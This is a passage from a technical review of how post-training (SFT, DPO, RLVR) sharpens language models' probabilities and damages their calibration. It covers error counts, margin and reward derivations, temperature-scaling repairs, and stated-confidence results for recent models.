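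OLMo 2, another family of models from the Allen Institute, changes in the same order on a different test. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce outcomes with specified frequencies and measured the total variation distance between the specified and produced frequencies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For OLMo 2, it was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. This suggests that every stage moves a model further from spreading its probability as a task requires, but it isn't a test of calibration, because the specified frequencies don't depend on whether the model knows any facts. The base models weren't good at the task either, and all of them failed when there were five possible outcomes.

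*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that in mathematics, models became more confident and more overconfident during the last stage, RLVR. All the models it tested on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions had an ECE above 0.3.

### How far to trust the counts

*The Alignment Paradox* reports inconsistent counts of confident errors for its base models. The base version of Mistral-7B has 97 in the main comparison and 63 in the test of chat templates. The stage-by-stage comparison reports 186, though for an earlier release of the model. The counts for Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for the Tülu 3 results, are 38, 23 and 63. Any claim of a 10-fold or 35-fold increase is very uncertain because it relies on dividing by these small and unstable counts.

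The accuracy figures conflict more seriously. Tuning lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in all five model families in the main comparison, but raised it by 9 to 15 points in four of those families in a breakdown by question set. Since the questions were the same, the differences must come from the prompts, the grading or mistakes. Confident errors increase from base to tuned models in every version of the comparison, so the results are much stronger evidence that these errors increase than of how much they increase.

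ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so the conflict also makes it unclear how much of the rise in these models' ECE comes from higher confidence. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because accuracy there either rose or hardly changed.

### Prompt format

Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the increase comes from the chat template, and the result differs from the one for MMLU. The table gives the number of confident errors on the 22,267 questions.

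| Model | Base | Tuned, template | Tuned, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase, but in two of the three models most of it depended on the template. Without the template, about half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. On MMLU, by contrast, the template accounted for less than a fifth of the average rise in ECE.

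The type of question may explain this. An MMLU answer is a single letter with or without the template, but on an open question the prompt can change how the model phrases its answer, and so the probabilities of its tokens. The base models were also given two worked examples and an instruction to answer with only the name, while the tuned models without the template were given only the question. Kim and Kang's tuned models assigned much lower probabilities to the same answers after a plain question than after a fuller prompt, so the plain-question counts may understate how much the weights changed.

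*Mapping from Meaning* argues that a model may give quite different distributions of answers to two phrasings of the same question. The paper uses "calibration" to mean AUROC, so its results concern discrimination. A careful comparison would test the base model and the tuned model with several prompts each, because testing each with only its best prompt mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

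### Answer length

Differences in answer length complicate comparisons on open questions. One example is the other line of models in *The Alignment Paradox*, in which Mistral-7B was trained with SFT and then DPO to make the chat model Zephyr. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO, while the average length of a wrong answer grew from about 3 tokens to 13 and then 41.

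Huang and colleagues argue that the count was low after SFT because the model wrote whole sentences, not because it had become more cautious. Most sentences contain words that could easily have been different, such as "official", and the lower probabilities of these words pull the geometric mean below 0.95. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341.

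But length can also distort the count in the other direction. A geometric mean of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of 0.86 for a whole answer of 3 tokens, 0.57 for 11 tokens and 0.12 for 41 tokens. In a long answer, many nearly certain tokens can keep the mean above 0.95 even if the model was quite unsure about the one name that matters. Some of the 655 confident errors after DPO may be answers of this kind.

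Huang and colleagues propose first-token entropy as a measure that doesn't depend on answer length. In the Zephyr model line, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. But a model that answers in sentences often begins with a word like "The", so low first-token entropy may reflect a consistent style rather than certainty about the answer. The Tülu 3 results are easier to interpret because answers stayed around three tokens long at every stage. First-token entropy fell from 3.63 for the base model to 2.82, 2.15 and 1.94 over successive stages of post-training.

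### Whether SFT does harm

Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between samples, which compares the meanings of answers and so avoids most of the problem with length. They tested the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT and DPO from a closely related Mistral-7B line. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained on the next-token loss, as in pretraining and SFT.

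It doesn't fit the harm from SFT in LLaMA-7B or the fourfold rise in confident errors in the Tülu 3 line. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also reports that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU, whichever tuning dataset was used. Mistral-7B-v0.3 provides related evidence, since its developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF. In the test with specified frequencies, its distance from the target was 0.26 greater than its base model's, compared with 0.15 greater for a Llama model trained with RLHF.

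The disagreement may arise because SFT teaches a model to match the frequencies in its own examples, which may not resemble the test questions. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* attributes the damage to calibration to this kind of mismatch. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) studied the opposite case, where the examples do resemble the test. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same data each time. The data covered the seven tasks they later tested, which ranged from news classification to trivia.

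SFT improved both calibration, cutting average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, and discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The comparison is useful because all three methods used the same data, but it does not show that ordinary SFT is harmless. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was repairing earlier damage as well as avoiding new damage. The examples also included judgments of whether answers were correct, which trained the model directly on what the test measured. Typical SFT data for an assistant neither repair such damage nor include such judgments.

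Before this extra training, the five open models that Xie and colleagues measured had average ECEs from 0.11 to 0.26, but their AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.81, so their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well. One of them, GLM-4 9B, apparently in its chat version, was well calibrated on the four classification tasks, with ECEs from 0.016 to 0.086, about as good as the base models on MMLU. On trivia questions without supporting text, its ECE was 0.315. For those questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

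## How post-training sharpens answer probabilities

A base model's probabilities describe how likely each continuation of a text is. Post-training favours responses that example writers, raters or automatic checkers approve of, which makes the probabilities work more like a rule for choosing an answer. Someone who thinks A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance, and who must name one, will say A every time. A tuned model that does the same gives A a probability near 1, and it will seem overconfident to anyone who reads that probability as its confidence.

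Suppose a model's beliefs about three possible answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that these beliefs are calibrated. Training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the three answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its expected reward is

R = 0.6 · q₁ + 0.3 · q₂ + 0.1 · q₃

Sampling in proportion to its beliefs earns the model an expected reward of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Always giving the top answer earns 0.60, and giving it 90% of the time while splitting the rest evenly earns 0.56. Moving probability to the top answer always raises the expected reward, so the best policy gives that answer every time (q₁ = 1). The model is still right only 60% of the time, so its answer probability now exceeds its accuracy by 0.4. Its sampled answers have improved, although its beliefs haven't changed.

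The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, whereas expected reward rises linearly as probability moves to the most likely answer, even past its true frequency of 0.6. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each option. A pretraining step changes the logit of answer i in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ is the answer's true frequency and qᵢ is the model's probability for it, so the changes stop when the two match. A step of training on reward changes the logit in proportion to qᵢ(pᵢ − R), where R is the expected reward. For a calibrated model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three changes are proportional to +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036. Further training keeps raising the top answer's probability at the expense of the others until that answer has nearly all the probability.

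In this example, sharpening requires no wrong labels and no preference for a confident tone. It follows from rewarding single answers.

### SFT and single target answers

SFT has no reward and uses the same loss as pretraining, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Huang and colleagues attribute its sharpening to training on a single target token at each position, which penalizes spread-out distributions. But pretraining does this too, so the loss alone can't explain the sharpening.

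The training data are a more likely reason. Fine-tuning repeats a small, fairly uniform set of examples, usually with one response per prompt, so the model has much less variation to match than in web text.

This narrowing also appears on questions with many acceptable answers, where a model's knowledge doesn't complicate the result. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and hammer made up 95% of those about tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories with comparable data on people, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's first responses.

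To find out where in training this happens, Parikh gave the same prompts to open models with published checkpoints and sampled 20 answers to each prompt. The table shows the entropy of the answers in bits. An entropy of 3.19 bits is equivalent to about nine equally likely answers, and 1.35 bits to about two and a half.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
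| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

SFT accounted for the largest drop in entropy in all three models, and for almost nine-tenths of the total drop in the 32-billion-parameter one. Part of the drop probably comes from the model learning to answer at all, since base models tend to wander when they continue a bare prompt. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities each model gave to about six common answers per category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the 32B model, SFT left that figure at 68% but raised the popular answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. On this measure, SFT mostly strengthened a preference that pretraining had already created, and the change was much smaller than the drop in entropy suggests.

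"Serendipity" is an exception. The 32B base model never produced it in 199 tries, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. It appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In the examples that teach tool use, it is the word that a simulated random-word tool returns most often. DPO and RL then cut its share to 7% and 2%, so later stages don't always reinforce a word that SFT made more likely.

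How much answers narrow also depends on the training recipe. DeepSeek V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, which comes from the same pretraining run but had further training, did so in only 7.

These prompts have no wrong answers, so the narrowing isn't itself overconfidence. On factual questions, though, the same process would make a model repeat one guess where it used to give several. Tülu 3's confident errors also began to increase at the SFT stage, although on trivia they kept increasing through DPO and RLVR.

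### DPO and the growing margin

DPO trains on pairs of responses, one chosen (w) and one rejected (l). Its loss depends on how far training has shifted the odds between them, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model called the reference:

Δ = ln[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − ln[π(l) / π_ref(l)]

loss = −ln σ(β · Δ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here π is the model's probability for a whole response, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss is 0.69 at the start, where Δ = 0. With β = 0.1 it falls to 0.31 at Δ = 10, 0.13 at Δ = 20 and 0.02 at Δ = 40. At Δ = 10, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

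Huang and colleagues prove that the slope of this loss is never zero at a finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers it. They are mainly concerned with facts the starting model doesn't know. Both responses then start out about equally likely, and the model can lower the loss by favouring one without any knowledge that justifies it.

Disagreement among raters would limit the margin. If 60% of raters preferred w and 40% preferred l, the average loss would be lowest at Δ ≈ 4.1, which still multiplies the odds by 58. But preference datasets usually record one judgment per pair, so the loss does not limit the margin.

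The theorem describes the direction of training, but two things weaken the case that it explains confident errors. First, the pull on the margin fades quickly, to 6% of its initial strength at β · Δ = 3.5. Second, the margin can also keep growing if the model moves probability from the rejected response to a third response. So the proof doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the chosen response's probability approaches 1.

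Their measurements show the effect building gradually. Over repeated passes of DPO on Mistral-7B, the average gap between the two highest logits at the first answer token grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth. At a gap of 3.61 the top token is 37 times as likely as the runner-up, and at 4.51 it is 91 times as likely. The gap did not keep growing like this in Qwen3-8B.

### RLVR and collapse onto one response

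The reward in RLVR has the same form as in the three-answer example. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* includes a proposition that, without a term rewarding varied output, any optimal model puts all its probability on one complete response, including the reasoning. The proof treats expected reward as a linear function of the response probabilities, and such a function reaches its maximum where one response has probability 1.

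This shows that collapse onto one response is optimal, but not that it is the only optimum. If three derivations all reach the right answer, a model that splits its probability evenly between them also earns the full reward. When there is only one right final answer, maximizing the reward does require putting all the probability on that answer. If models also settle on a single derivation, the cause must be the training process, for example because a response the model happens to sample more often also receives more reinforcement.

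In GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the paper's experiments, the training signal comes only from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It sharpens the model's probabilities by pushing it to answer those questions consistently. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, here eight, and scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If five of the eight are right, each right one scores +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the question has no effect on training.

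This doesn't yet explain overconfidence on new questions, since putting nearly all the probability on right answers would be justified. According to the paper, a model's output changes smoothly with its input, so extreme probabilities learned on training questions carry over to similar new questions. But whether an answer is right can change abruptly from one question to the next.

In one experiment, GRPO training on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its solutions. The paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but a solution of several hundred tokens could hardly reach 0.88 that way. The figures are probably per-token averages, in which case the increase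 partly reflects more predictable writing.

Across five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but a measure of error on overconfident answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The gain in accuracy lowered overall ECE even though overconfidence grew. Under the published formula, the overconfidence measure can't exceed ECE, so the paper presumably averages it over the overconfident answers alone.

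### A penalty for leaving the starting model

RLHF usually limits sharpening by charging the model for moving away from its starting distribution. It maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, and the best distribution has a simple form:

q(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(reward / β)

DPO relies on the same relationship, with β playing the same role. Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which match their chances of being right. If the reward for each answer equals that chance and β is 0.1, the weights are 0.6 · e⁶ and 0.4 · e⁴, a ratio of 1.5 · e² ≈ 11, so the probabilities become about 0.92 and 0.08. Without the penalty they would become 1 and 0. The table shows the results for other starting probabilities, again with two possible answers.

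| Belief in the top answer | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 0.1 | Probability, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 | 1 |

With a heavy penalty, the model stays close to calibrated. With β = 0.1, it is badly overconfident, but its probabilities still rise with its beliefs, so they still indicate which answers are safer. Without a penalty, every row is the same, so the answer probability carries no information. Parikh cites work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that common RLHF settings with this penalty still have a distribution with a single peak as their target.

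Huang and colleagues tested the effect of β by running one pass of DPO on a tuned Mistral-7B, using 3,000 preference pairs. ECE was 0.357 before DPO and rose to 0.370 with β = 0.2, 0.377 with 0.1 and 0.389 with 0.05. Confident errors rose from 1,595 to 1,630 and then 1,701 as β fell. SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, raised ECE to 0.390. These changes are in the direction the formula predicts but small, partly because a single pass stops well short of the optimum.

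### Repairing confidence with a temperature

If post-training only sharpens the probabilities, a simple correction called temperature scaling should undo it. This method divides every logit by a constant T before the model converts the logits into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. No temperature changes which answer is most probable, so the accuracy of that answer stays the same.

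In the example with β = 0.1, sharpening multiplies the log odds of the top answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 4.6 to 6. A temperature of 6 turns the four sharpened probabilities back into 0.55, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.85, close to the original beliefs. So a single temperature can undo most of the sharpening that this kind of training causes.

Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in a real model. Their RLHF-trained assistant appeared very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They described this as a quick experiment and cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

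*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports much weaker results with a single temperature, fitted on general instructions and responses unrelated to the test questions. In Llama-2-7b-chat, it lowered ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They suggest that the tokens that carry facts are a small part of ordinary text, so a temperature that suits the average token leaves the model too confident on the factual ones.

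Their alternative is a small added network that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. The network learns to raise the probability of the target token where the model's first choice was right, and to flatten the distribution where it was wrong. This cut ECE on MMLU to 0.125, and on TriviaQA from 0.221 to 0.069. For Qwen-7b-Chat, however, ECE on TriviaQA fell only from 0.272 to 0.254.

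Most of the improvement on MMLU came from lowering the average confidence. The repair reduced Llama-2-7b-chat's Brier score from 0.313 to 0.227. The model got 47.4% of the questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.474 would have reduced the score to 0.249. The repaired confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, and some of the information it uses to do so may have come from the internal state rather than the original probabilities.

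The right temperature also varies with the type of question. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four tuned models on multiple-choice questions. When the temperature was fitted on questions of the same kind, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.06. Fitting it on general instructions instead improved calibration in two models and worsened it in the other two. In a Tülu model built on Llama 3.1, ECE was 0.178 without temperature scaling, 0.022 with the temperature fitted on the same kind of question, and 0.251 with the one fitted on general instructions.

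One proposal is to train the model again with an objective that favours spread-out predictions as long as the model still fits its training data. After retraining on general instructions, the Tülu model had an ECE of 0.105 on the multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.5%. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell further, from 59.8% to 51.6%. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, so it remains the better choice when the questions are predictable.

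### Whether the uncertainty survives

AUROC, which measures discrimination, is a better test than ECE of whether post-training destroys information about uncertainty or only rescales it. A wrong scale alone can produce a large ECE, but any rescaling that keeps confidence values in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a large fall in AUROC would mean that the model had lost information.

Huang and colleagues report that agreement between ten sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, close to chance, in tuned ones. In 68% of the tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors, repeated sampling gave the same wrong answer.

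The 0.51 probably covers only answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.95 or more, since the detailed results for such answers are nearly the same, at 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Agreement can hardly help tell right answers from wrong ones there, because when a model gives an answer a probability of 0.95, most sets of samples will agree almost completely either way. Within this group, the answer probability still had an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral-7B and 0.72 in Qwen3-8B.

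Over all answers, the loss looks much smaller. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, the AUROC of answer probabilities on mathematics fell from 0.796 to 0.749 during RLVR, though the starting model had already been post-trained. Xie, Liu and Yao found similar values for tuned models on other tasks. Post-training seems to move the probabilities of many answers into a narrow range near 1, where agreement between samples can't tell the answers apart, but the order of the probabilities remains fairly informative.

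A model's internal states hold more information about whether its answer is right than its output does. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Mistral-7B to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. In the later layers, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.81 before DPO and 0.77 to 0.80 after ten passes. The "base" model here was probably the tuned model from which DPO started, because the true base model made too few confident errors for the test, which needed 2,000. The result therefore shows that heavy DPO doesn't erase the information, but not whether other stages of post-training do.

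One prompt also revealed some of this information. Huang and colleagues told models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Qwen3-8B then withheld 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident correct answers. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B withheld less than 10% of their errors.

### Where confidence forms inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the state after each layer, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. The gap between the two highest logits stayed at 0.3 or less through about the first 85% of the layers, then passed 4 within about three layers, whether the answer was right or wrong.

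They conclude that overconfidence arises in the last layers. However, they selected only answers with a final probability of 0.95 or more, so the gap had to be large by the end, and it grew in the same way in the base model's few confident errors. The test shows where the model settles on a confident answer, which both versions do at about the same depth. The clearest difference between them came earlier, at layer 16, where the tuned model's distribution was already much narrower than the base model's. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, because training never requires their states to be decodable by the final output step.

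When the tuned Mistral-7B made a confident error on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked sixth in the final distribution. On the more obscure facts in PopQA, it ranked 42nd. When asked who directed *Star Wars*, the model answered Guillermo del Toro with a probability of 0.99. George Lucas ranked third halfway through the network but 42nd by the next-to-last layer. On obscure questions, restoring calibration would mostly help the model abstain, because the right answer often ranks too low for the model to produce it.

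### Limiting the margin

If DPO sharpens because its loss always rewards a larger margin, capping the margin should reduce the sharpening. Huang and colleagues capped β · Δ in the loss at a value of at most 3.8, and lower when the starting model is less certain about the prompt. Once a pair reaches the cap, its loss is constant, so the pair no longer affects the model.

They compared this version with standard DPO over ten passes on the tuned Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy and the number of confident errors on the 22,267 trivia questions.

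| Passes | Errors, standard DPO | Errors, bounded DPO | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The reduction was only 2.4% after one pass but reached 35% after eight. The ceiling is loose, so few pairs reach it early in training. At the uncertainty typical of this model on the trivia questions, the ceiling is about 3.5, and by the time a pair reaches it, the loss's gradient has fallen to 6% of its initial value. Bounded DPO therefore mainly protects against overtraining and does not undo earlier damage. The model already made 1,615 confident errors before DPO began, compared with fewer than 200 for its base version. The model's ECE also kept rising under the bounded loss, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363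 after ten, compared with 0.410 for standard DPO.

Bounded DPO also appeared to make the remaining errors easier to detect. Among answers with a probability of 0.95 or more, the AUROC of agreement between samples was 0.535 before DPO, 0.508 after standard DPO and 0.658 after bounded DPO. A ceiling can stop DPO from removing information about errors, but it doesn't explain why the model had more of this information after bounded DPO than before.

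## The confidence models state when asked

Most people who use a chatbot never see its answer probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is, and it will write a number or a phrase. Tuned models usually state high confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. Base models do this too, though less strongly, so post-training contributes less to overconfidence in these statements than it does in answer probabilities.

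### Clustering at the top of the scale

Xiong, Hu and colleagues ran one of the early systematic tests in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, first posted in 2023. They tried several ways of asking models how confident they were. The models were miscalibrated with every method, mostly because they were overconfident. The researchers suggested that models may be imitating the way people express certainty.

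Newer models also tend to state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three tuned models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) answer each question in a training set ten times and state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the confidences stated for wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as those for right answers.

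Confidence that hardly varies can't reflect how difficult the questions are. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B further training with a reward for calibrated confidence, then tested it on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems. The model's success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found extreme overconfidence in the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B. When a short prompt asked for an answer and a percentage, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, but got only 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554.

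The confidence a model states also depends on the form of the request. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B 450 very short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The answer follows if the story rules out red and white, but is open if it rules out only white. On the 300 open stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it had to complete a sentence about the object with words such as "is" or "might be", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as certain.

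The 80% may overstate the problem. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to the yes/no question, and a model that correctly concluded that the story left the question open could reasonably have replied 5. All three figures come from one small model running without step-by-step reasoning.

The confidence models express in ordinary words can be just as uninformative. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models MMLU exam questions in five languages. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, half of them confident and half hedged. Human annotators sorted GPT-4o's replies by how certain they sounded, and classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. When the models expressed near-absolute certainty, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 39% and Llama 3.1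 8B 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, but the Llama models were about equally accurate however strongly they phrased their answers.

Without such examples, models rarely say how certain they are. Earlier experiments that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on answers with no stated certainty even more than on emphatic ones.

### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

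Developers publish hardly any calibration results, so figures for leading models come mostly from outside testers. The longest public series is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and the leaderboard reports the root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

RMS error = √[ Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (accₘ − confₘ)² ]

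It squares the gaps between accuracy and confidence that ECE uses, so large gaps count for more. With the same bins, it is never smaller than ECE.

In April 2025, Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, also published the mean stated confidence of four OpenAI models. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures for newer models as of 1 May 2026, but not their mean confidence.

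| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3, high effort | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | – | 47% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | – | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | – | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | – | 51% |

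For the four OpenAI models of 2024 and 2025, the calibration error nearly equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so almost all of the error is overconfidence. Between o1 and o3, accuracy rose by 12 points and stated confidence fell by 38, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the drop in confidence. A developer can evidently change a model's stated confidence within a few months. The four newer models in the table are much more accurate than o3 but have larger calibration errors.

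As of November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard got 54.8% of questions right and had a calibration error of 39%, so its mean stated confidence was at most about 94%. The next most accurate model got 46.5% right and had a calibration error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard.

The selection of questions inflates these errors, because the organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed on it. Suppose a calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and gets ten of them wrong. On a test made up of those ten questions alone, it would look 90 points overconfident. The effect should be strongest for the models used in the selection and weaker for later ones.

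A test on open problems in mathematics avoids this kind of selection. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two focused sessions. The model stated a probability for each and then worked on them for nearly three weeks. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance.

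The ratings were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems it rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 it rated higher, and the AUROC was 0.714. Since the list left out problems rated below 50%, the study can't show whether lower ratings were too high as well. The model was also forecasting a future attempt, which may be harder than judging an answer it has already written.

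On ordinary tasks, results for the same generation of models range from clear overconfidence to almost none. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other, where the evidence was buried.

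GPT-5.6-sol was better calibrated in a test on faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared mean stated confidence with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on real and generated portraits. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a mean confidence of 87.5% and a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. But GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were underconfident by 3 to 7 points. In July, GPT-5.6-sol's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. The July models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the earlier models' did.

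*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found a lower Brier score for the larger model within each generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, had the worst score at 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these differences may reflect more right answers as well as better calibration. On questions that no one could know the answer to, strong models defaulted to 25% confidence even though their guesses were right far more often than that.

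The models were overconfident by 51 points on open conjectures, by 16 on agents' questions and not at all on portraits. This is roughly what one would expect if their stated confidence varied much less than their accuracy. The results suggest that overconfidence is greatest on the hardest questions, but they don't show that leading models are overconfident about everything.

### Base and tuned models on the same measure

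None of these tests includes a base model, so they can't show where the overconfidence comes from. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six base models and their tuned versions the same questions about confidence. For each MMLU question, they asked separately how likely each of the four options was to be correct. The model had to reply with a percentage or with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1. They also measured P(True). The table gives mean ECEs over the six models, with the researchers' earlier figures for answer probability in the top row.

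| Measure | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made both kinds of stated confidence less well calibrated in all six models, with or without the chat template. The base models' ECE was just over a quarter of the tuned models' for answer probabilities but almost two thirds for stated percentages, so much of the error in stated percentages was already there before post-training.

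The models behind these averages differed widely. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.17 for the base model, 0.21 for the tuned model without the template and 0.41 with it, so the template accounted for most of the rise. Without the template, the tuned Gemma 3 27B was close to its base version (0.55 against 0.52), but with it the error was much higher (0.68). But in Llama 3.1 8B, the template reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.51.

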